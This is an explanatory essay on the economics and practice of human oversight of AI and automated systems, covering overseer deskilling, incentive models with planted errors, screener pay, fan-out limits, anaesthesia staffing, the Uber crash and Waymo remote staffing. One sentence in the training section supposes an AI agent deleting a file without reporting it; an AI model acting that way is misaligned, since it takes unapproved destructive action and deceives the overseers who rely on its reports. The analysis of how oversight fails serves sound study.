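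Bainbridge raised a harder problem for anyone who hopes to preserve the old skills. Companies often install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then ask the operator to check those decisions. If the computer works faster and weighs more factors, the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites a test of doctoral-level science questions on which human experts score about 65% and the leading AI model about 94%. If their mistakes are independent, only the model is right on 33% of questions (0.94 × 0.35), and only the expert is right on 4% (0.06 × 0.65). So when exactly one of them is right, it is the model about nine times in ten.

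An expert who overruled that model whenever they disagreed would therefore do more harm than good. They would need another way to find the few cases where the model is wrong, such as running a test, looking up a source or measuring something again. Unaided skill helps them choose the right test and understand the result, but isn't enough by itself.

### AI as a teacher

AI might also teach people the skills they need to check it. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI lets them do that they couldn't do before. About 37% described such work, and developers also reported learning new skills. These are self-reports from employees of a company that sells AI tools, and developers who can do unfamiliar work with AI may not be able to judge that work.

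The trials give this idea limited support. People who asked the AI for hints or explanations did about as well afterwards as people who had worked without AI, though not clearly better, so AI need not prevent learning. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, only the people who generated the code and then questioned the assistant about it clearly beat the average of those without AI. They scored 86%, but there were only two of them. Liu and colleagues also describe an earlier trial in which practising mathematics with GPT-4 harmed high-school students' later unaided work, and a version designed as a tutor only partly prevented the harm.

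Most of these experiments used assistants that gave answers on request. An assistant that made learners attempt each problem first might teach them better than practice alone. Employers who wanted overseers to learn this way would have to give them time, since people in a hurry tend to ask for the answer.

### What training overseers get, and whether short courses work

Many overseers, such as Google's contract raters, get very little training. Neither the EU's AI literacy duty nor a certificate in AI governance requires practice at finding errors. Some professions do more. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a paper on a Norwegian trial, reports that the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy recently published a curriculum on using AI safely. Nuclear reactor operators have to requalify on simulators.

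People may be able to learn checking as a separate skill. Advait Sarkar of Microsoft Research, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, wants training programmes to teach critical thinking specific to AI use. Mitchell and colleagues propose lessons on typical AI errors, on telling fluent output from correct output, and on noticing one's own fatigue. The lung specialists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed had worked out their own ways to check an AI tool's results, but these depended on a deep knowledge of lung scans.

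In a laboratory study, *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues gave some participants in a simulated flight task a short course on automation bias. The training reduced errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice from the machine, but not errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning. A similar course might help a loan officer reject a bad recommendation but do little to help an engineer notice that an AI agent has deleted a file without reporting it.

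Letting trainees experience failures seems to work better than telling them failures can happen. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an automated adviser. Those who had received wrong advice in training later checked the adviser's recommendations more thoroughly, but still not always completely.

Practice can also be too narrow. Of the 16 pilots Casner and colleagues tested, seven said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments in their airline's regular training. These seven handled the simulated faults no better than the other nine, though with groups this small, only a very large benefit would have shown. But Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse the same few failures, which would teach pilots to recognise those and little else. Bainbridge had warned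 that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems. She also thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence.

Short courses therefore look useful but limited, and none of these studies followed people long enough to see whether the benefit lasts. Regular unaided work is the more obvious remedy for decaying skill. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, and Mitchell and colleagues and the World Economic Forum's article both call for knowledge workers to practise without AI.

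Employers may find it hard to enforce work without AI. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the next pilot about a quarter did so despite explicit warnings. Enforcement is easier in a clinic that can switch off the software for a day, as the Polish clinics did, than in an office where workers can open a chatbot on their phones.

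Supervised tests without AI would show who can still do the work. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a programming practice site with no enforced limits on AI and linked them to entrants in two supervised contests that ban it. The patterns suggest that the contests' qualifying rounds select people who use AI to supplement their practice and exclude those who use it to replace practice. Everyday output is a less reliable guide to skill, because both groups can produce the same work with AI. Wu and colleagues found the same problem with their puzzles, where people's scores with AI overestimated how well they later did alone. An employer who picks overseers by how much they get done with AI may choose people who cannot check its work.

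## Pay, turnover and the incentive to check carefully

An overseer who has the skill to find errors still needs a reason to look for them. Looking takes effort, and employers usually can't see how hard an overseer looked, because a careful check and a careless one produce the same approved output whenever the AI was right. Employers can respond by tying pay to results, so that careful checking earns more, or by offering a wage high enough that good people apply and stay.

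### The contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School argue that tying pay to results gets harder as AI improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. When the AI rarely errs, a worker who approves everything is almost always right, so an employer who rewards right answers is mostly paying for the AI's work. According to *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Wharton's summary of their research, a rational firm might delay adopting a better AI, drop the human check and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people alert.

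Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, put the argument in a more general form. In their model, the AI gives a wrong output with probability p. A worker chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, which costs them c(e). If the AI is wrong, the worker notices and corrects the error with probability q(e). The final output is then right with probability

1 − p(1 − q(e)).

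In a simple version, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, so each extra bit of effort costs more than the last. If the employer pays R for every correct output, the worker's expected pay minus the cost of effort is

R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2.

Extra effort raises expected pay at the rate Rp and adds to the worker's burden at the rate e, so the worker increases effort until e = Rp. The table shows what it takes to get an effort of 0.5, at which the worker catches half of the AI's errors.

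| AI error rate (p) | Reward needed (R) | Expected pay per output at effort 0.5 | Expected pay for approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 4.50 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 49.50 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 499.50 |

In every row, the careful worker earns only 0.25 more than one who approves everything, for effort that costs 0.125. Nearly all the rest of the careful worker's pay is for answers the AI got right by itself.

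Yin and colleagues prove that the problem extends well beyond this example. If pay rises by a fixed amount for each correct output, and workers care only about their average pay, the payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. Random spot checks don't help, because an employer who checks one output in ten must offer ten times the reward for each output checked. For more complicated rules based only on accuracy, such as bonuses for a high overall score, they prove a weaker lower bound that grows with log(1/p) if workers are neutral about risk. Both bounds become infinite as p approaches zero, but the first grows much faster. When p falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p grows a hundredfold and log(1/p) threefold.

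The weaker limit holds only if the number of tasks is fixed, because an employer can do much better by judging larger batches as errors become rarer. Suppose p = 0.1% and the employer pays a bonus of about 824 for a batch of 1,000 outputs, but only if all of them are right. A worker who makes an effort of 0.5 throughout earns the bonus 61% of the time, compared with 37% for one who approves everything, and is better off even after the cost of the effort. Expected pay is about 0.50 per output instead of 499.75. But the employer must find out whether all 1,000 outputs were right, and an employer who could do that cheaply wouldn't need the overseer.

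The paradox also depends on the assumption that employers can't take money from workers. At p = 0.1%, a fine of 500 for every missed error would produce the same effort of 0.5, and the average fine would be only 0.25 per output. But if pay just covered the effort and the average fine, one missed error would cancel the pay from more than 1,300 outputs, and few people would take that job. The threat of dismissal acts as a milder fine, since a worker who loses a good job loses the difference between it and their next best option. For a rater on $15 an hour without health insurance, that difference may be close to nothing.

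Effort may also stop abruptly. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who either accepts the AI's answer or solves the case alone. Solving takes effort, so the person may rationally accept the AI's answer even when their own would have been more accurate. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) find that tiny differences in people's ability to verify an output can lead to sharply different behaviour. An employer might therefore have one overseer who checks diligently and another, almost equally able, who approves everything.

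### Planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose paying overseers for catching errors that the employer has planted. A *sentinel task* is a case in which the employer knows the right answer and deliberately shows the overseer a wrong one. If a share ρ of tasks are sentinels and the overseer earns a bonus b for correcting each, then in the simple version of the model

e = ρb.

The formula no longer includes the AI's error rate, so with sentinels (planted errors) in 5% of tasks and a bonus of 10, effort is 0.5 however good the AI is. The overseer corrects half of the sentinels, so the expected bonus is 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25 per task. The employer also pays a basic wage and the cost of making the sentinels, but neither needs to rise as the AI improves. Sentinels should also reduce the low-prevalence effect, because an overseer would encounter an error in about one task in 20 instead of one in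 1,000.

This motivates the overseer, but it doesn't make oversight good value. In 10,000 tasks, the bonuses come to 2,500. At p = 10%, the overseer also catches 475 real errors, so the bonuses cost about 5 per real error. At p = 0.1%, the overseer catches about five, at more than 500 each. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much harm a missed error does.

Yin and colleagues also tested their scheme on data from an opinion survey and a protein study, where it cut the budget needed for a given precision by roughly 80% and 70% respectively. But they assumed that workers would follow the model's formula and did not test whether real workers do.

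Planted errors help only if looking for them also turns up real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest planting errors by altering correct AI outputs or by reusing old AI errors that people have corrected. Altering outputs is easy to do in bulk but may create mistakes the AI would never make. Yin and colleagues argue that overseers could hardly recognise reused errors without checking the output, which is what the employer wants them to do. However, reused errors are all ones that somebody once noticed, so overseers could become very good at finding those while still missing the kind that everybody misses.

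GAO's *Aviation Security* (2000), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, describes a precedent from airports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was installing X-ray machines that occasionally projected a fictional gun or bomb onto the image of a passenger's bag and recorded whether the screener spotted it. The FAA wanted to keep screeners alert, train them and measure their performance. It also planned to use the results to set standards for the companies that employed them, which would have put pressure on the companies rather than directly on the screeners.

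The FAA's experience with another kind of test shows how planted targets can mislead. Its agents posed as passengers and carried test objects through checkpoints. Some were standard items such as guns, and others were simulated bombs, which were harder to spot. In 1999 a larger share of the tests were easy, and the combined detection rate for carry-on bags rose even though screeners had got worse at finding both kinds of object. In a hypothetical case, if screeners catch 80% of easy objects and 40% of hard ones, and the two are equally common, they catch 60% overall. If they then slip to 75% and 35%, but four tests in five are easy, the overall rate rises to 67%. An employer that planted easier and easier errors could likewise record rising vigilance while more real errors got through.

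### Why an employer might stop paying for careful work

Employers may also decide that careful work costs too much. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model a worker who can choose high effort, which guarantees a good output, or low effort, which produces one with probability q. The employer can't write effort into the contract and can't fine the worker. To make high effort worthwhile, it must pay at least

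(cost of high effort − cost of low effort) ÷ (1 − q)

for a good output. Fahn and colleagues assume that AI makes passable work much easier and excellent work only a little easier. This widens the gap between the two costs, so the wage that secures high effort goes up.

Suppose a good output is worth 100 to the employer, low effort produces one 80% of the time, and the worker has no better offer elsewhere. AI lowers the cost of high effort from 10 to 9 and of low effort from 6 to 3.

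| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pay needed for high effort | 20 | 30 |
| Employer's profit from high effort | 80 | 70 |
| Employer's profit from low effort | 74 | 77 |
| Job the employer offers | High effort | Low effort |
| Worker's pay minus the cost of effort | 10 | 0 |

The employer switches to a low-paid job that requires little effort. Its profit falls from 80 to 77 and the worker's gain falls from 10 to zero, so both would have been better off without the AI. They may still end up with it, because workers can start using AI without asking the employer.

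Fahn and colleagues call this a modern form of Braverman's deskilling, in which workers keep the task but the job gets worse. They offer no data on overseers, but their assumption about effort seems to fit the work, because approving a plausible AI output takes almost no effort and verifying it can take nearly as long as ever. Under the model, overseers' pay would also depend on how easily they could find good work elsewhere. If they could find it easily, the employer would have to pay more even for the low-effort job and would save less by offering it.

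### Experiments on effort under better AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people work less when the AI is better. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 job applications and judged the applicants' mathematical ability. Some had no AI, some had an AI that was about 75% accurate, and others had one that was about 85% accurate. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application.

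The effect on accuracy was small. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. Collins doubts that the difference between the two AI groups would reappear if the experiment were repeated. The instructions differed in several ways besides the accuracy figure (one AI had performed "well" and the other "very well"), and the main result was only just statistically significant. Collins also points out that recruiters would have been right 85% of the time if they had simply followed the better AI. Recruiters with that AI made less effort, but they still overruled it often enough to lose about ten points of accuracy.

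Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran a larger test in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. In its first stage, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements were true, after seeing an AI's estimate of the probability. They earned 35 cents for every correct answer, plus a chance to win $20 that rose with their accuracy. The simple model predicts that people paid this way would make no effort when the AI was certain. They spent about 40% less time on statements the AI was certain were true than on those where it was undecided, and some of the remaining time must have gone on reading the statement and entering an answer. But they overruled confident predictions too often, mainly because they overrated their own information.

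In the second stage, Agarwal and colleagues compared the same people with and without the AI's estimate. Seeing the estimate lowered three measures of effort by 9 to 11%, but accuracy rose from 68.9% to 72.3% because the added information more than made up for the lost effort. They estimated that the drop in effort barely affected the quality of people's own judgment, except on statements the AI rated very likely false.

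Both experiments support the claim that better AI reduces effort, but not that effort collapses. Neither tested the rare errors that would make the paradox strongest. Dell'Acqua's better AI was wrong about 15% of the time and the fact-checking AI about 27%, whereas an overseer may have to watch a system that errs once in a thousand cases. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models workers who misjudge what the AI can do, and finds that this misjudgment helps determine whether a better AI improves the joint result. An overseer who distrusts a very good system may keep checking long after it is worth the effort.

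Agarwal and colleagues then estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which classified 86.4% of the statements correctly when it could search the web. If people saw its estimates and made every decision, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. If people decided only the 13.9% of cases where the model was least certain, accuracy would be 86.7%, barely better than leaving everything to the AI.

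Sending people only the doubtful cases would also ease the contracting paradox, because the relevant p is the error rate among the cases they see. Suppose an AI is wrong in 1% of cases, and software can pick out the 10% of cases that contain 80% of the errors. The error rate among those cases is 8%, and the reward needed for an effort of 0.5 falls from 50 to 6.25. Wharton's summary similarly recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. The drawback is that nobody checks the remaining cases, where the AI is confident but occasionally wrong.

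### Motives other than money

People also work carefully because they find the job worthwhile. In the SMART model, which synthesizes decades of research on work design, good work is stimulating, open to mastery, autonomous, relational (connecting people with others) and tolerable in its demands. Cedric Faas and colleagues have applied the model to AI oversight in two small studies.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes a study in which 12 people with grading experience had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most participants began by regrading every answer themselves, which they found inefficient and frustrating. One who looked for students the AI might have failed unfairly had a better time. When participants designed their own software for the task in groups, two groups left out the button for accepting each mark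 so that overseers wouldn't feel they had to regrade every test.

For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), Faas, Dargasz and colleagues followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Besides teaching and marking, the tutors reviewed at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant. They found the task manageable but repetitive, and one complained that it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They also couldn't tell whether their comments made any difference. Mostly the comments didn't, because the lecturer wanted to assess them before letting them affect students, and the researchers used them to change the assistant only once.

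In the ninth week, the researchers added features to the tutors' software. Tutors liked being able to choose which conversations to review and to share odd ones with colleagues. Seven of the eight reported a greater sense of mastery afterwards, but all except one felt equally or less connected to other people. Tutors still had doubts about whether the work mattered, and Faas and colleagues conclude that better software can't remove those doubts if overseers can't see their corrections changing the system.

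These studies are too small to say much about overseers in general, and they concentrate on how people experienced the work rather than how many errors they caught. They do expose something the contracting models leave out, since those models treat checking purely as a cost. Whether adding other motives would rescue effort depends on what people enjoy. One tutor described giving feedback on the AI's misbehaviour as "a dopamine hit". If catching an error gives a worker satisfaction worth v, effort in the simple model becomes

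e = (R + v)p,

which still shrinks to nothing as errors become rare. But if the worker gets satisfaction m from each unit of careful checking, whatever it turns up, then

e = m + Rp.

With m = 0.3, effort never falls below 0.3. Variety, contact with colleagues and pride in doing the job properly could all sustain effort in this way. The pleasure of seeing corrections improve the AI probably can't, because a very good AI leaves little to correct.

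### Airport screeners under private contractors

American airport screeners are a useful case because their pay changed a lot and government agents regularly tested whether they could find weapons. From 1973 the FAA required airlines to screen every passenger, and most airlines hired security companies to do it. By 2000 almost 100 companies employed about 18,000 screeners, who had to complete 12 hours of training in a classroom and 40 on the job.

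GAO found that some companies at many of the largest airports paid new screeners $6 an hour or less, and at some airports the starting wage was the legal minimum of $5.15. At one airport, screeners started at $6.25, while a fast-food restaurant started its workers at $7. In the year to April 1999, turnover at 19 large airports averaged 126%, or about 126 departures for every 100 screening posts. The rate ranged from 37% in Honolulu to 416% in St Louis. One airport trained 993 screeners over about a year and still employed 142 of them at the end. An earlier study found that about 90% of the screeners at any checkpoint had less than six months' experience.

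The companies had little financial reason to pay more. At $6 an hour, 52 hours of training cost $312 in wages. With turnover of 126%, that came to about $390 a year per post, plus the cost of recruiters and trainers. Raising the wage by $1 an hour would have cost about $2,000 a year per full-time post. The FAA could fine an airline up to $11,000 when a screener missed a standard test object, so the raise would have had to prevent about one maximum fine a year for every five or six posts to pay for itself through fines alone. There was no fine for missing one of the harder simulated bombs.

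In FAA tests in 1978, screeners missed 13% of the objects hidden in carry-on bags, a rate the agency and the airlines called "significant and alarming". By 1987 they were missing about 20%. Investigators blamed turnover, low pay and poor training both times. From 1997 the government kept the results secret, although the FAA admitted they were unsatisfactory.

GAO also visited Belgium, Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands. Screeners in most of these countries earned more than American screeners and received longer training. In Belgium they earned about $14 an hour. The five countries reported annual turnover ranging from below 5% to about 50%. When the FAA and one of these countries tested their screeners with the same objects and procedures, the foreign screeners found more than twice as many objects, so the American screeners must have missed more than half.

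GAO warned that it could not establish whether the higher pay was the cause. The countries differed in other ways that could easily matter. Abroad, governments or airports were responsible for screening, while in the United States the responsibility fell to airlines, which wanted passengers to reach their flights. Some countries searched passengers by hand more often, and all five let only ticketed passengers through the checkpoint, so screeners had fewer people to examine. Comparing American airports with each other would have been more informative, since turnover varied more than tenfold under the same national rules, but outsiders could not do this because the test results were secret.

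### Airport screeners as federal employees

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress gave the job to a new federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). By the end of 2002, federal employees had replaced the contractors at nearly all airports. They started at a salary of at least $23,600 a year, almost twice what a full-time screener on $6 an hour had earned, and received federal health and pension benefits. Roughly a fifth of them left each year after that, a small fraction of the earlier rate.

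Screeners still failed covert tests. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past them in 67 of 70 attempts. In 2017 the network reported a failure rate of around 80% in a new round. A large rise in pay and a much more stable workforce had not made the checkpoints reliable. But these figures don't show that federal screeners were worse than the contractors' staff, who had missed 20% in 1987, because the earlier tests used standard objects, whereas the later investigators set out to exploit weaknesses in the system. Some of the later failures also came from equipment and procedures.

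TSA employees earned less than comparable federal workers until July 2023, when the agency raised their pay by more than a quarter on average. Attrition then fell sharply. The failed tests of 2015 and 2017 were years before the raise, so they can't show whether it improved detection, and the government doesn't routinely publish newer results.

Pay clearly affected how long screeners stayed, but nobody has shown that it affected how many weapons they found. Better pay may have helped indirectly, by keeping screeners long enough to make training them worthwhile. But working at a checkpoint gives screeners very little practice at finding weapons. In 1999, about 18,000 screeners found 1,570 firearms, or one for every 11 or 12 screeners. At that rate, even a screener who stayed ten years would probably find no more than one or two, and would almost certainly never find a bomb. Better pay can keep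 screeners long enough to learn what ordinary bags look like, but they have to learn what a bomb looks like from projected images and tests.

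## How many systems one person can oversee

Many overseers of AI supervise several systems at once. Their employer decides how many, and assigning each person one more lowers the cost of oversight without lowering anyone's pay. Since the early 2000s, when roboticists wanted single operators to run teams of robots, they have studied how many one person can handle.

### The fan-out formula

In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a measure called *fan-out*, the number of similar robots one person can keep working. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on military robot swarms, sets out the two quantities it depends on. Neglect time is how long a robot can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator has to spend on it at each visit. Then

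fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

If an AI agent works unattended for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of review, the overseer can review five other agents while it works. The fan-out, or the number of agents one person can oversee, is therefore 20 ÷ 4 + 1 = 6. Six 4-minute reviews fill the whole 24-minute cycle, leaving no time for a break or a hard case.

Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a system spends waiting for attention. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, needs a moment to recall what this one was doing, or hasn't noticed that it needs help. If each agent waits 6 minutes, the fan-out falls to

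20 ÷ (4 + 6) + 1 = 3.

This version treats the 6 minutes as lost to the overseer too. That is right if the overseer spends them working out what the agent has been doing, but it underestimates capacity if the agent is only waiting in a queue. In a standard queueing model where running and review times vary randomly around their averages, an overseer with six agents is busy about 81% of the time, and each agent waits nearly 6 minutes per cycle. All six still get reviewed, but on average only four are running at any moment, compared with five if they finished one at a time at even intervals. In Cummings and Mitchell's own drone models, waiting times cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mostly because operators lost track of what was going on.

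Experiments with robots have found similar limits. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood found little benefit from adding more than about eight simulated robots in a search task, though they thought the limit depended heavily on the task. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites earlier work in which one operator could command eight to twelve robots. It also notes that operators spend much less time on each robot when they can direct many with a single command. This helps less with AI agents, because an operator who starts many agents with one instruction still has to check each agent's output.

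Fan-out measures how many systems an overseer can keep running, whether or not the overseer catches their errors. Overseers partly choose the review time in the formula, so fan-out goes up when they skim. The table keeps the agent's unattended time at 20 minutes and changes only the review time.

| Review time per output | Fan-out | Outputs reviewed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3 | 6 |
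| 4 minutes | 6 | 15 |
| 2 minutes | 11 | 30 |
| 1 minute | 21 | 60 |

Suppose one output in ten contains an error, and the overseer catches half of the errors in a 4-minute review but only a quarter in a 2-minute one. In an hour of 4-minute reviews, the overseer catches an average of 0.75 errors and misses 0.75. In an hour of 2-minute reviews, they still catch 0.75 but miss 2.25. The employer gets twice the output and three times the missed errors, but a dashboard that counts finished tasks shows only the increase in output. Real catch rates may not fall this fast, but someone has to measure them because they can't be derived from the formula.

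### Anaesthesiologists who cover several operations

Medicine has better evidence than robotics on whether staffing ratios affect harm. In many American hospitals, one anaesthesiologist supervises several operations at once while a nurse anaesthetist or a trainee doctor stays with each patient. *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (Burns and colleagues, 2022) used sign-in and sign-out times from 23 hospitals to calculate how many operations each anaesthesiologist was covering. The study included 578,815 adults who had major non-cardiac surgery between 2010 and 2017, and it matched patients at different staffing ratios by patient, operation and hospital characteristics. The outcome was death within 30 days or one of six kinds of serious complication.

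| Operations covered at once | Patients | Deaths or serious complications |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% |

The difference between the first and last rows is 0.69 percentage points, or about one more patient harmed in every 145. The rise from the first row to the second is much smaller, about one in 526, and its confidence interval only just excludes no effect.

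These ratios weren't assigned at random. A hospital may have each anaesthesiologist cover more operations on the same days that it is short of nurses and recovery beds, and matching patients by age and illness doesn't correct for that. The data on complications came from discharge codes, which hospitals record partly for billing. Sachin Kheterpal, one of the researchers, acknowledged in the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload* that other studies need to replicate the finding. Still, harm rose with each increase in the ratio, as it should if the ratio matters. This happened even though every patient had a trained clinician in the room, a safeguard that AI agents usually lack.

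Part of the danger is that critical moments can overlap. An anaesthesiologist has to be present at moments such as when the patient goes under, and these can happen in more than one operating room at once. At two rooms per anaesthesiologist, a suite of 24 rooms would have 12 anaesthesiologists. *Larger anesthesia practitioner per operating room ratios are needed* (Dexter, Epstein and Titler, 2024) reports that such a suite needed at least 14 for one to be present at every critical moment on more than 90% of days.

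In 2012, Epstein and Dexter used one hospital's records to estimate how often no supervising anaesthesiologist would be free for a critical moment somewhere in the surgical suite. This would happen on 35% of days if each covered two rooms, and on 99% of days if each covered three. Most such lapses presumably harm no one, since the clinician in the room can start without the anaesthesiologist or wait. The American Society of Anesthesiologists objected in a letter, *Flawed Model Misrepresents the Impact of Anesthesiologists to Patient Safety* (2012).

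Many AI systems can wait too. If an agent has drafted a contract, reviewing it an hour later does no harm, so the overseer can work close to the fan-out limit. But an overseer needs spare time when an agent is changing a live database, for the same reason the hospital needs its two extra anaesthesiologists.

### Uber's change from two operators to one

Uber tested its self-driving cars with two people on board. One sat at the wheel, and the other watched the system's behaviour and logged events on a laptop. In October 2017 the company switched to one operator per car. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

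The US National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation of the crash as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Rafaela Vasquez had been operating the car for about 19 minutes. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away, as the safety magazine ISHN reported, but it never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Vasquez began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Police found from video recorded inside the car that Vasquez's eyes had been off the road for nearly a third of the trip.

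The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also listed three contributing failures by Uber: poor assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of its operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from watching a system that normally works. The investigators found that removing the second operator had given the remaining one more to do and had removed a safeguard against this complacency.

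The second operator had also been a check on the first. Uber encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke its safety rules, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. The company also had a policy of randomly checking in-car video, but it could not give investigators any record of when it had checked for phone use. Its self-driving division had no safety manager or comprehensive fatigue policy.

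If two people each look away a third of the time, independently, both are looking away only a ninth of the time. In practice they may chat, or each may relax because the other is there, so the benefit is probably smaller. One crash is also too little evidence to establish how much a second operator helps. But a second operator would very likely have noticed a driver looking at a phone for several minutes, and Uber put two people back in each car when it resumed testing at the end of 2018.

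Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carries a prison sentence of at least a year, ABC15 reported. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). Under the plea agreement, the conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

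She was not powerless, though commentators often cite her case as an example of a moral crumple zone. She had a working brake and steering wheel, and an attentive driver would probably have had time to use them. But she lacked the conditions that keep people attentive, because Uber had given her a dull task with little to do and had removed the colleague who might have kept her alert. Penalties for looking at a phone don't change how people respond to such work.

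### Meat inspection with fewer federal inspectors

In a traditional American slaughterhouse, federal inspectors stand along the line and examine every carcass for disease and contamination. In the late 1990s the US Department of Agriculture began a pilot in which plant employees sorted the carcasses first and removed the visibly bad ones. An appeals court ruled in 2000 that the law required federal inspectors to examine the carcasses, not just watch the employees sorting them. The department then placed a federal inspector at the end of the line. It offered this arrangement to chicken and turkey plants generally in 2014 and to hog plants in 2019.

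A traditional chicken line running at 140 birds a minute needed four federal inspectors, so each examined 35 birds a minute. Under the new system, one inspector sees all 140, or one bird every 0.43 seconds. A second federal inspector works away from the line, checking hygiene and taking samples. On the largest hog lines, the number of inspectors fell from seven to three.

The department argued that inspectors can see a tumour or a smear of faeces but not the worst dangers, such as *Salmonella*. It therefore wanted fewer people looking at birds and more time spent on sampling and hygiene. Its risk assessments predicted nearly 5,000 fewer illnesses a year from poultry and about 2,500 fewer from pork. These forecasts came from models and depended on what inspectors would do with the time they saved.

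The evidence from the pilot was weak. In 2013 the department's inspector general found that three of the pilot's five hog plants were among the ten with the most violations nationwide. Those high counts may partly reflect the plants' large size and the extra time inspectors spent looking for hygiene violations. GAO concluded the same year that the department had not thoroughly evaluated the pilots. Some inspectors who worked in pilot hog plants later said that the company's sorters lacked training and missed defects.

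The inspector at the end of the line will probably catch a smaller share of bad carcasses than before, because the birds arrive four times as fast and, if the sorters do well, few are bad. The plant as a whole could still catch a larger share. If sorters remove 90% of bad carcasses and the inspector catches only half of the rest, 95% never reach a customer. If sorters remove only 50%, the same inspector raises the total to 75%. Safety therefore depends mostly on the sorters. Their employer loses money on every carcass they reject, and federal rules don't require sorters to pass any particular course.

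Line speeds have been disputed separately. The 2019 rule removed the limit of 1,106 hogs an hour for plants in the new system, but a federal judge struck down that part in 2021 because the department had not considered injuries to workers. In February 2026 the department proposed to remove the hog limit again and to raise the limit for chickens from 140 to 175 a minute, which would give the lone inspector about a third of a second per bird. Many plants had already been exceeding the existing limits under individual waivers.

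An AI company makes a similar change when it uses software to screen outputs before people review them. The remaining reviewers will see fewer errors and probably miss a larger share of them. The company can only tell whether the change was worthwhile if it also measures the errors the software misses. The Department of Agriculture expanded its system without good evidence of this kind.

### Remote staff for driverless cars

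In response to questions from the US Senate in early 2026, Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that about 70 of its remote staff were on duty worldwide at any time, roughly half of them in the Philippines, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per person, though some of the cars will be parked or charging.

A fan-out of 43 is possible only if each car runs unaided for at least 42 times as long as it takes to help it. If a typical request takes 30 seconds, each car must run for at least 21 minutes between requests. Figures from Cruise, a former rival owned by General Motors, suggest that companies assign each person fewer cars than the limit allows. In November 2023 its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that remote staff were assisting its cars 2 to 4% of the time, which would allow 25 to 50 cars per person if staff never paused. Cruise said it had one person for every 15 to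 20 cars, so its staff would have been busy 30 to 80% of the time.

Staff who share a queue can each cover many cars because requests from different cars usually come at different times. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and many of Waymo's cars asked remote staff at the same time to confirm that it was safe to cross a junction. Cars stood still in the road while they waited. Waymo said afterwards that the spike in requests had created a backlog and that the delays had added to congestion.

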